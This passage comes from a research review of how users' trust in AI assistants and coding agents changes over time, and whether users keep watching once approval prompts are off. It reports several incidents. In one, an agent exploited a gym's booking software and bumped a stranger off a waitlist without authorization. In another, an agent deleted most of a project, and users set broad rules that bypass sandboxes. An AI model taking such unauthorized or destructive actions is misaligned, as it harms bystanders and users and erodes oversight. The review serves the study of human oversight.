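In Guo and Yang's model, the order of successes and failures doesn't affect the final level of trust. If the failure in the example comes first, trust drops from 0.50 to 0.29, and ten successes then raise it to 0.71. Trust also ends at 0.71 if the ten successes come first, though it is higher along the way.

The main evidence for lasting damage is a 1998 study by Fox and Boehm-Davis, which Lee and See describe. When reliability started low and later improved, people's trust and reliance remained lower than they would otherwise have been. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then declined. But a poor initial period gives people many reasons for doubt, so the study doesn't show that a single early mistake has the same effect.

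Driving studies, by contrast, have found that trust can recover fully after a fault. Jieun Lee cites two, by Hergeth and colleagues and by Körber and colleagues. In the experiment by Kraus and colleagues, a highly automated car occasionally asked the driver to take over because the system had failed. According to Jieun Lee's summary, trust dropped right after such a request but otherwise kept rising as the car drove without errors. These failures were rare, and the car announced them, which may have made them easier to forgive than an error the driver discovered alone.

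Much of the disagreement may come from whether people keep using the system after it fails. Drivers in a simulator keep seeing how the car performs, but an operator who distrusts a pump's automatic controller and takes over by hand no longer sees what the controller would have done. Lee and See suggest this as one reason trust doesn't fully recover in the pasteurisation plant.

The counting model produces this effect if we add Lee and Moray's finding that people delegate when trust exceeds confidence in their own skill. Suppose the person in the example has a self-confidence of 0.45. Their trust starts at 0.50, so they try the agent. If the first action fails, trust falls to 0.29 and they go back to working by hand, so trust stays at 0.29. If the same failure comes after ten successes, trust falls only to 0.71, so they keep using the agent, and 18 more successes bring trust back to 0.86.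 The person gives up the agent in the first case and relies on it in the second, although each case includes exactly one failure. Lee and See also argue that small differences in initial trust can push people towards fully automatic or fully manual control.

An early failure probably does lasting damage to trust mainly when it makes people stop using the system. After a bad first week with an agent, a user who turns the approval prompts back on still sees what the agent proposes, and their trust can recover if the proposals are good. But a user who stops giving it database work won't find out if a later version is much better at it.

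An experiment could check this by giving people the same fault early or late and requiring half of each group to keep using the agent. If, among those required to continue, the early group still trusted the agent less after seeing as many successes as the late group, first impressions would have an effect of their own. If the difference appeared only among people who were free to stop, the lack of new evidence after stopping would explain it.

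## Does longer use of AI assistants make trust more accurate?

In experiments with current AI assistants, people's trust becomes more accurate when someone tells them which answers were right, but there is little evidence that it does so without this feedback. Most of these experiments took place in a single session. Most studies that cover weeks or years rely on people's reports of how they feel about a tool and don't measure its reliability, so they can show whether trust rose or fell but not whether it became more accurate.

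### Advice that was always right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied an assistant's track record and whether people learned about it. In the first of four experiments, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and answered those again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for in each conversation. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

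On the fifth question the model always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded how often the student switched to its answer. They had picked a question the student was unsure about, so they estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. In fact, 95% switched among students who had seen the model get all four earlier questions right, and 61% among those who had seen it get all four wrong.

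The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who were never told the correct answers. The model's record no longer affected switching, which was about 90% in every group.

Because the first two experiments took place at different times, the third randomly assigned 420 students to receive the correct answers or not. It also made the last question harder by having the AI argue against the correct answer that the student was most confident about. About half of the students saw only a one-line hint giving the AI's answer, without a conversation. The fourth experiment recruited 386 American adults online, 123 of whom served as advisers, and compared these human advisers with GPT-5. It told all the decision-makers the correct answers.

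The last three columns show how often people adopted the adviser's answer on the last question, depending on its record on the first four.

| Experiment | Decision-makers | Told correct answers? | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Conversation | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2. Conversation | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. Conversation | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
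| 3. Conversation | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3. One-line hint | 103 | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3. One-line hint | 114 | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4. GPT-5 | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4. Human adviser | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the third experiment's conversations, people who received feedback followed the reliable model 46 percentage points more often than the unreliable one (p < 0.001). Without feedback, people followed the unreliable model 10 points more often, a difference that could easily be chance. If the 97 people were split about evenly, the 95% interval runs from roughly 30 points more often for the unreliable model to 10 points more often for the reliable one. People could therefore calibrate their trust a little without feedback, but by far less than 46 points.

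Feedback showing that an assistant has been right four times is a good reason to trust it more, but it also makes the first serious mistake harder to catch. In the third experiment, the last answer was always wrong. Among people whose feedback showed that the model had been right every time before, 67% gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of. Without feedback, 38% of people using the same model did so.

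### Does reliance grow with a good record?

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained. In their fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question, before it had any track record. After four correct answers, it persuaded 90%, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.217).

However, that comparison makes any increase harder to see, because GPT-5 argued for the truth on most of the first questions but only about half of the last ones. When the researchers used only first questions with the same mix of true and false answers, the success rate rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041). A third version gave weaker evidence (p = 0.098). The 67% and 38% in the third experiment also suggest that confirmed successes can increase reliance, at least when people start out sure of their own answer. The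 evidence that reliance grows is limited, partly because reliance often starts so high that it has little room to grow.

Relying heavily on an assistant at the start isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants in the first experiment got only 49% of the 30 questions right on their own, about as well as they would have done by guessing. A chatbot that hasn't been told to mislead people would probably do better. In the fourth experiment, 94% of those advised by GPT-5 correctly guessed that it was an AI, so they may have drawn on what they knew of similar products. Continuing to follow an assistant after four consecutive errors is more clearly a mistake, but most people had no way of knowing about the errors without feedback.

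The assistants in the experiments also differed more in accuracy than those users normally have to tell apart. Four outcomes are enough to distinguish an assistant that is always right from one that is always wrong. But an assistant that is right 95% of the time has an 81% chance of getting four out of four right, and one that is right 99% of the time has a 96% chance. Even with perfect feedback, a user would have almost no idea after five conversations which of these two they had.

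### Noticing mistakes without becoming more careful

People sometimes recognized that an assistant was unreliable and followed it anyway. Students in the first experiment rated the always-wrong model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% took its advice on the last question. In the second experiment, where nobody learned the correct answers, students rated the always-right model as making fewer errors than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 out of 7), but followed both equally often. Questionnaires alone would have shown some calibration that was absent from the students' behaviour.

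Students also resisted many of the false claims. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, the model persuaded 81% of students who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet students who had just seen four wrong answers were no more cautious on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Similarly, a developer might refuse an odd command, never learn whether it was dangerous, and be no more cautious about the next one.

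Even when told about the errors, people couldn't tell why the assistant made them. Students in the first experiment thought it about equally likely that the always-wrong model had made genuine mistakes and that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. The reason matters when deciding whether to keep using the assistant, because one that is bad at physics may still be useful for other things, but one instructed to mislead isn't safe for anything.

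Two studies mentioned earlier gave people feedback after each of 30 decisions, and neither found that this made trust accurate. In the data that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed, participants who changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy at least once began each task about 30 percentage points off, on average, and were still 21 points off after seeing ten outcomes. Those who never changed their estimate stayed about 30 points off, although the feedback they saw was just as surprising.

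In *Adjust for Trust*, doctors made diagnoses with help from a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time, and they got feedback on every case. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Some of this probably reflects differences between doctors, since each experimental condition had only about 20 of them. Still, the feedback didn't ensure that doctors could tell which advice to take.

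### Ten days with GitHub Copilot

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 computer science students at the University of California, San Diego, in spring 2025. About half had never used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The students filled in a trust survey at the start and end of an 80-minute lecture on Copilot, which included 13 minutes of hands-on use. They then had ten days to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines with Copilot's help, and took a third survey afterward.

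| Survey | Compared with | Trust increased | No change | Trust decreased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the lecture | Start of the lecture | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| After the project | Start of the project | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

The two rows use different baselines, so the 36.6% did not necessarily trust Copilot less than when the study began. A student whose trust rose from 2 to 4 in the lecture and fell to 3 in the project would count as an increase and then a decrease, despite ending higher than they started. Of the 26 students whose trust fell during the project, 14 had reported an increase after the lecture.

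With only 71 students, the percentages are also imprecise. The 95% intervals for the share reporting decreased trust are roughly 10% to 27% after the lecture and 26% to 48% after the project. Shah and colleagues report a significant difference between the two surveys (p = 0.03), but their test normally assumes that different people answered each survey, and the same students answered both.

They also report that trust rose on average. The rise was clearest for statements only loosely related to trust. Agreement with "I know what will happen the next time I use GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.59 to 3.58 out of 5 during the lecture, and students also became keener to use it. Agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.96 to 3.08 and then to 3.15, but neither increase was statistically significant.

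The reasons students gave suggest that their trust changed in response to how Copilot performed for them. Of those whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code, and of those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code. Students in both groups could run the program to see whether the new feature worked, unlike those in the second experiment by Jones and colleagues. Both groups may have judged their own experience correctly, but the study didn't measure how often Copilot was right for each student, so it can't show whether anyone's trust became more accurate.

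The lecture doesn't isolate the effect of first use either, because the instructor explained how language models work and deliberately showed both good and bad output. Copilot has also changed since then. One student complained that it couldn't find the right file even with the entire code base as context, but a current agent that searches a project by itself might not fail that way. The percentages are a poor guide to how students would react to today's tools, though a demanding project still seems likely to lower some of the trust that a demonstration creates.

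### Studies lasting months or years

*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. This is the longest experience with an AI system in this literature. The experts could clearly point out the system's flaws but had come to trust it anyway. Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted that trust, because they made the system harder to understand and control.

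The experts also overrode decisions they knew were correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being. Someone counting overrides would have mistaken this for distrust. The interviews relied on people's memories of how their trust had developed, and anyone who had given up on the system early was less likely to be interviewed. The interviews are good evidence that people can keep trusting a system despite knowing its flaws, but weak evidence on whether their trust matched the system's actual performance.

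*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. The share of participants using AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Participants remained confident that ChatGPT's solutions were correct but became less confident that they could prove it on difficult and complex problems. If this pattern is real, it is worrying because people were relying more on answers they felt less able to check.

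However, the three surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 respondents, recruited by convenience sampling, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. People also joined and left between surveys, and at least 15 of the 36 in the second can't have taken part in the first. The rise in daily use therefore may not mean that anyone changed their habits.

The study's accuracy figures have a similar problem. The shares of respondents who correctly solved four increasingly hard problems were 95.2%, 81.0%, 66.7% and 47.8%. The first three percentages fit a group of 21 people and the last a group of 23, so they may not all describe the same people. On the hardest problem, respondents' belief in their answers exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points, but the survey included the belief question only for those who had used ChatGPT. These results justify a larger study, but they shouldn't carry much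 weight before then.

In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over repeated sessions, people in every condition came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and told it more about themselves. They may have come to see it as more competent because they had learned what it was good at, or because they liked it more and felt closer to it, which isn't evidence that its next answer will be right.

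*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) questions whether trust explains continued use. Its participants seemed to weigh what an assistant let them do against the consequences of an error, and the gains influenced further use more than errors did. Someone who decides this way could use an AI more every month without coming to think it more accurate. Growing use therefore wouldn't by itself show growing trust, and neither would the rise in auto-approval among Claude Code users.

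Longer experiments remain rare. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) points out that most studies of AI-assisted decisions measure trust and reliance immediately after a single session. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), controlled trials can identify causes but usually last only weeks, while field studies capture natural use but give researchers much less control over what causes a change.

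### Why trust rises in some studies and falls in others

The studies differ in several ways at once, so no single factor can explain all the results.

| Study | Duration | Feedback | Stakes | What it measured | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jones and colleagues | One session, five questions | Correct answers, or none | No reward for accuracy | Reliance and ratings | Calibration only with feedback |
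| Biswas and colleagues | 30 trials | After every trial | Experimental tasks | Estimated accuracy and reliance | Some estimates improved; many never moved |
| *Adjust for Trust* | 30 decisions | After every decision | $0.10 per correct answer | Trust and reliance | High trust went with more over-reliance |
| Shah and colleagues | A lecture, then ten days | Students could run the code | A course project | Trust | More increases at first, more decreases later |
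| Hümmer and colleagues | Six months | No systematic feedback on everyday use | Everyday use and test problems | Use and confidence | More use, less confidence in checking |
| Kahr and colleagues | Several years | Results seen at work | Real deliveries and colleagues | Recalled trust | Trust grew despite known flaws |

Feedback seems to matter more than duration. Five short conversations with feedback were enough to tell good assistants from bad ones. The second experiment showed no reliable change across its questions when there was no feedback, and more conversations of the same kind would presumably have added little. Students in the ten-day project received a form of feedback, and some gained trust while others lost it.

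People's initial trust also affects how much it can rise. The adults who got advice from GPT-5 already followed it 83% of the time when they disagreed, so even excellent advice could hardly increase their reliance. The Copilot students began slightly below the middle of the scale on most questions, which left more room to rise. They then moved from a small exercise to a large program, which was harder, and Copilot's mistakes became more visible.

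Higher stakes could make trust more or less accurate. Someone who could lose a customer's data has more reason to check the AI's actions and may learn more about it by checking, but they may also have a deadline that stops them. The studies can't settle this because most of the experiments offered participants little or nothing for being right, and the field study had no comparison group with less at stake.

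### Rising trust in a system that is itself improving

Trust should rise if an assistant gets better, but a trust questionnaire doesn't show whether a rise is justified. Suppose a user expects an agent to get 70% of its database changes right in January and 85% in July. If the agent's reliability also rose from 70% to 85%, the user was well calibrated both times. If it stayed at 70%, the user was accurate in January but 15 points too trusting in July. If it rose from 70% to 95%, the user was accurate in January but 10 points too cautious in July, despite trusting the agent more.

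Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the assistant's accuracy, so any difference in reliance between groups had to come from its record and what people knew about it. In ordinary use, however, companies may replace the model several times over six months. Kahr and colleagues found in their interviews that attempts to improve the planning system sometimes disrupted trust in it. Trust can therefore fall for a while after a system improves, and it can also rise just because an unchanged system has become familiar.

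Researchers could separate these effects by giving the assistant the same test tasks each time they survey its users, then comparing its improvement with the change in trust. They could also keep some users on the old version. If trust rose as much among them as among users who got the new one, the improvement couldn't explain the rise.

### What remains unmeasured for agents that act

In nearly all of these studies the AI gave advice, and the worst immediate result was a wrong answer. No published study seems to have followed people for months as they used an agent on their own work, while measuring how reliable they expected it to be for each kind of action, how reliable it was, and which actions they checked. Without all three measurements, researchers can't tell whether a developer who stops confirming test runs but still checks deletions has correctly learned which actions the agent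 does reliably.

Developers also get uneven feedback on an agent's work. They soon find out whether the code works, much like the students who learned the correct answers, but they may never discover a data leak. Their trust could therefore become fairly accurate about the agent's programming but stay badly wrong about its security.

A company could provide the missing feedback by having independent reviewers audit a random sample of each user's approved actions and sharing the results with half of the users. If feedback works as it did in the experiments, those users' estimates should become more accurate, while the others' should change much less.

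This would work best for common mistakes, because even checking every action and finding no mistakes is weak evidence about rare ones. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, about 61% of users would see no harm in 500 actions. To estimate how often rare mistakes happen, users would need results pooled across many people and broken down by type of action.

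## Once confirmation is off, do users keep watching?

Without approval prompts, a user learns what an agent has done only by watching it work or by checking the result. Many developers say they still do both. But in experiments, people mostly catch visible failures and often miss less visible ones, and they monitor automation poorly when they have something else to do. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on Claude Code's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, so many users no longer see most approval prompts, though they never chose to turn them off.

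Experienced users may have moved from approving each step to supervising the whole task, which is how Anthropic interprets its finding that they interrupt more often. Or they may have stopped paying attention. The two readings predict different behaviour:

| | If users supervise the whole | If users stop paying attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interruptions | Early in a wrong approach, and more often on risky work | Rare, or only after an obvious failure or a long wait |
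| Later review | At least as thorough as before, since it replaces the prompts | Short, and limited to whether the result runs |
| Errors found | Hidden errors as well as obvious ones | Mostly obvious ones |

### What developers do while the agent works

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. They usually did so because the agent had misunderstood the task, chosen an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. Someone supervising the work as a whole would look for these kinds of problems, which concern its direction.

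Supervision can also start before the agent does anything. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that oversight begins during configuration and planning and continues through verification. Developers who spend time on the plan may need to interrupt less later. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

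Other accounts sound more like inattention. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. Another gave the agent a prompt, did something else and came back to inspect only what it had built. But the interviewers had asked for occasions when people accepted AI output without evaluating it carefully, so the answers don't show how common this is.

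Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* used telemetry from Claude Code to compare human involvement in turns of different lengths. Its publisher sells software for measuring engineering teams. The study classed involvement as low if the person was active for at most 30% of the turn. Involvement was low in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile of length and in 83% of the longest 0.1%.

Part of that difference follows from the definitions. Jellyfish defines a turn as a stretch of agent activity between two human inputs, so a very long turn is one in which nobody typed for a long time. If a developer types for one minute, the human share is half when the agent works for one minute and about 1% when it works for 94, even if the developer reads every line as it appears. The share measures time at the keyboard, not how closely the developer was paying attention. There was also little to watch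 in some long turns. One agent spent over three hours waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish.

In the same data, long turns with low involvement left much more code to review later. They added about 11,800 net lines on average, compared with about 1,000 for long turns with high involvement. Someone who read 500 lines an hour would need about three working days to review 11,800. If developers are reviewing code later instead of confirming each action, most of them can't be reading all of it.

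Users seem to rely on shortcuts instead of watching. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. These shortcuts are usually reasonable, but they fail when the agent departs from the plan or the tests don't cover the mistake. Developers know this to some extent. In the *Hedwig* survey, 13 of the 21 respondents worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code, which would make such bugs harder to spot.

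### Confident reviewers and silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues tested the third prediction in the table, on errors found. They had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent, and recorded where they looked, what they clicked and how confident they felt. Each participant encountered correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, and code with a defect that made the checks fail.

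Participants easily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and they remained highly confident. Many did review the work, but some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect and misinterpreted it. After a visible failure, people checked more carefully, but only for a short time.

This result partly fits both readings. People kept checking, as the supervision reading predicts, but they mostly found the obvious errors, as the inattention reading predicts. The experiment compared kinds of error, not people before and after they turned off confirmation, so it doesn't show whether long use of automatic modes makes detection worse. People who know that a laboratory is tracking their eyes are also probably more careful than they would be at their own desks.

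### What glancing and undoing can catch

How much a watchful user can prevent depends on how long the error takes. Suppose a user glances at the agent's output every five minutes. If the agent deletes a folder in two seconds, the chance of a glance falling in those two seconds is 2 in 300, or about 0.7%. The user would have to look every four seconds to have an even chance of seeing the deletion, and would usually still be too late to stop it.

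An approval prompt blocks a command until the user answers. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but that is still about 20 times 0.7%. For fast, destructive actions, even carelessly read prompts protect users better than occasional glances do.

The comparison changes if the agent spends forty minutes on a wrong approach, such as rewriting a module that only needed a small fix. Each step may look harmless, so a user answering prompts could approve them all. A user who glances every five minutes gets eight chances to notice the problem. If they recognize it in 30% of glances, they have a 94% chance of stopping the agent before it finishes. If they are distracted and recognize it in only 5%, the chance falls to 34%. So paying attention helps a lot with slow errors but hardly at all with fast ones.

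Version control, which stores successive versions of a project's files, can repair some of the fast errors. One command restores a deleted file if the developer had committed it (saved a version of it). Work since the last commit may be lost, and so may files that the developer told version control to ignore. Later review can deal with other errors. A bug that the agent introduces does little harm if somebody finds it a few days later, before the code reaches customers.

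Neither method helps much once data has left the machine. For example, an agent trying to fix a failed connection might send a settings file containing a password to an outside service, then solve the problem by changing one line. The developer reviews that line, finds it correct and accepts it. The developer could change the password, but only after discovering the leak. Wu and colleagues likewise note that commands and file reads may have effects that leave no trace in the code.

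Agents can also change things that belong to other people. The Indian Express reported that an Australian man asked an OpenClaw agent that used a Claude model to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent exploited vulnerabilities in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened, and removed a person ahead of him from the list. The man hadn't authorized it to get him a place by any means necessary.

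The story comes from the man himself, and the article doesn't give his approval settings, but the agent evidently chose these steps without him approving each one. If he had checked only the result, he would have seen roughly what he had asked for. A stranger lost their place on the list, and restoring files on the man's computer wouldn't have put them back.

### Reliable automation and divided attention

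*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the standard experiment on complacency. Forty people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either low or high, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

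After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation with changing reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of later research also linked complacency to competing tasks. It concluded that both experts and novices are prone to complacency, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it.

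This is discouraging for users of coding agents, because people often delegate a task so that they can do something else. A developer who only watches one agent may monitor it well, but one who is also answering email is like the participants who had to steer. Practice with the agent probably won't solve this by itself.

A more accurate system may also lead people to make less effort. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) models this with a recruiter who sees an AI system's assessment of a candidate and can either follow it or investigate. Investigating is worth the effort only if the assessment leaves enough doubt. If the effort is worth a tenth of the value of a correct decision, the recruiter investigates only when the chance that the candidate is suitable is between 10% and 90%. A more accurate system produces more assessments outside that range, so the recruiter follows more of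 them unchecked, including some wrong ones. This is a sensible choice for the recruiter, but combined accuracy can still fall because a small gain in the system's accuracy may not make up for the lost investigation.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed mathematical ability in 44 job applications. He randomly assigned each recruiter a near-perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, and they got feedback on the first 12 applications. The main analysis covers the other 32 and excludes 19 people who failed an attention check.

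Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent 9 to 10 seconds longer. Those with the 85% AI spent about 1.5 seconds less than the group without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The worse AI made people work harder, but the better AI didn't clearly make them less attentive than they would have been alone, so the paper's title overstates the result.

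The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Jason Collins, an economist who criticized the study in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), calculated from the study's tables that recruiters made the right choice about 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the worse AI and 74% with the better one. The last two figures don't differ reliably (p ≈ 0.5). Recruiters with the worse AI did score higher on a measure that also counted how confident they were, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

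Collins also points out that recruiters would have scored 85% by always following the better AI, so using their own judgment lowered their score by about 11 percentage points. Closer attention improves results only if people can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Likewise, a developer who often interrupts a sound approach may do more harm than one who leaves the agent alone. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, because the treatment was weak and the result barely reached statistical significance, but he is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. He also notes that the instructions used warmer praise for the better AI, so it's unclear whether the wording or the accuracy figures caused the effect.

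### Drivers after a month of practice

Driving studies follow the same people over time, which usage data from coding agents mostly don't. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization, and MIT's AgeLab gave ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for a month. Its Pilot Assist system controls speed and keeps the car centred in its lane, but the driver must stay ready to take over. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that after a month drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

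IIHS recalculated those figures after finding errors in how it had coded the video. They are imprecise because there were only ten drivers, and the second can be very large simply because people rarely let go of the wheel at first. But the direction is plausible, and later work partly supports it. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a four-week study of 29 people in the same model of car, in three groups with different versions of the software. All three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. Two became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, recruited from people who drove a lot on highways, didn't change, but was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

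In a second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. If the car didn't detect their hands on the steering wheel, it reminded them to apply a slight force to it, then gave louder warnings if they didn't respond. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of louder warnings fell by 64%.

The drivers had learned to respond before the warning escalated. Around the alerts, however, they looked away from the road and did other things more often than before, and they took their hands off the wheel again sooner afterward. Counting only escalations would therefore wrongly suggest that they had become more attentive. Interruption counts for coding agents could mislead in the same way, because a user can interrupt for an obvious reason and otherwise pay little attention.

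Drivers have only seconds to react and can't undo a crash, so looking away from the road for ten seconds may be more dangerous than looking away from a sandboxed agent for ten minutes. The studies are good evidence that attention to automation can decline within weeks, but we can't infer from them how much attention a coding agent needs. Even for cars, IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to measure.

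### When looking less often makes sense

A user who looks less often as an agent improves may be making a good decision. Suppose each glance costs the user c minutes, the agent starts down a wrong path λ times per minute on average, and each minute on that path wastes w minutes of the user's time. If the user looks every T minutes and always recognizes the problem, a wrong path lasts T/2 minutes on average before they stop it. The total cost per minute is

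c / T + λ × w × T / 2

which is lowest when

T = √(2c / (λ × w))

If a glance takes 15 seconds (c = 0.25), the agent goes wrong once every 100 minutes (λ = 0.01) and w = 1, the best interval between glances is about seven minutes. If the agent becomes four times as reliable, the best interval doubles to about 14 minutes, so the user looks half as often, and the total loss also halves. We would therefore expect a sensible user to monitor an improving agent less, so a drop in monitoring doesn't by itself prove complacency.

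Drivers seem to adjust in roughly this way. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) calculated how long drivers should look at a touchscreen with lane centring on and off, and compared the results with data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles. The model slightly overestimated glance lengths with lane centring on and underestimated them with it off. Drivers therefore responded to the automation less strongly than the model predicted, although other traffic and pedestrians may explain some of the gap.

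Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed also said they adjusted their checks to the task. One wouldn't use AI output directly for high-priority work but readily accepted it when little was at stake. Another checked the system at first but became "mindless" once it was doing a good job.

Sampling well requires a good estimate of λ, and users who miss errors will underestimate it. Someone who notices only one error in four will look half as often as they should. The best interval also depends on the work. It falls from seven minutes to about 85 seconds if the agent moves from a test file to a live database, where a minute on the wrong path does 25 times as much harm. The formula applies only to errors that last long enough for someone to interrupt them, so it doesn't justify leaving two-second deletions unguarded.

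## Does friction keep users careful or drive them around it?

Frequent prompts lead some users to choose looser settings, though nobody has measured how many. Friction can also make people more careful, but the best experiment on this added steps designed to make people think, and ordinary approval prompts lack such steps. Asking less often reduces interruptions, but so far little evidence suggests that it makes people better at catching the bad actions that remain.

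### How prompts can leave users less safe

Trębacz and colleagues describe three ways Codex users respond to frequent prompts. Some switch to Full Access mode, where the sandbox no longer blocks malicious code or data theft. Some write allow-rules so broad that they cover almost anything. Others keep the prompts but approve commands they don't understand, because they are tired or lack the expertise.

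OpenAI reports direct observations only for the broad rules. In its internal traffic, a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself in bypass mode. These users worked at an AI company, so knowing about the risk evidently isn't enough to prevent such rules. But OpenAI gives no rate, and it doesn't show that the same people would have written narrower rules if Codex had asked for approval less often. It was also introducing a feature that replaces the user's approval, so it had a reason to present friction as dangerous.

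*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* provides cases from outside the companies. It collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most (205) came from GitHub issues, where users publicly report software problems. The researchers coded 80 reports as auto-approved, meaning the user had turned on a mode that allowed every action. They write that users accept this risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. That is plausible, but the researchers' label records only the user's setting, not the reason for it.

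One report does show a restriction leading to the harm it was meant to prevent. A user of Cursor, another coding tool, disabled its delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Incident reports can't give the rate of harm per user, because they don't include the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The 80 auto-approved reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode. But these percentages can't show whether bypass mode is more dangerous than other settings, because the reports cover 13 tools and 83 of them describe a flaw without any demonstrated impact. People who lost files after turning off the prompts may also be less likely to report it out of embarrassment, or more likely to out of anger. Calculating a rate would require counting all sessions in each mode and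 all the harm in them, including harm that nobody reported.

The idea that people run out of patience with security measures is much older than AI agents. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Employees decided mainly by the burdens and benefits they experienced or expected for themselves. People comply up to a point, and then their compliance declines. Beautement and colleagues therefore advise organizations to use people's limited willingness to comply where compliance matters most.

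Suppose a developer reads 30 prompts a day and clicks through the rest. If the agent sends 100 prompts and one, at a random position, is harmful, the developer has a 30% chance of reading it. If the agent sends only 30, the developer will read it. The figure of 30 is invented, and 17 interviews can't show how large the budget is or how quickly it recovers. The brain-scan studies of security warnings also found that attention falls from the second exposure, which looks more like a gradual decline than a budget that suddenly runs out.

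### Friction that makes people think

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", steps that interrupt quick judgement at the moment of decision. In the study, 199 people recruited online saw pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended and explained a swap, but identified the right ingredient only 75% of the time.

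Some participants saw the recommendation immediately. The forcing designs put something in the way:

- The participant had to click a button to see the recommendation.
- The participant made a decision alone, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.
- The participant waited 30 seconds for the recommendation to appear.

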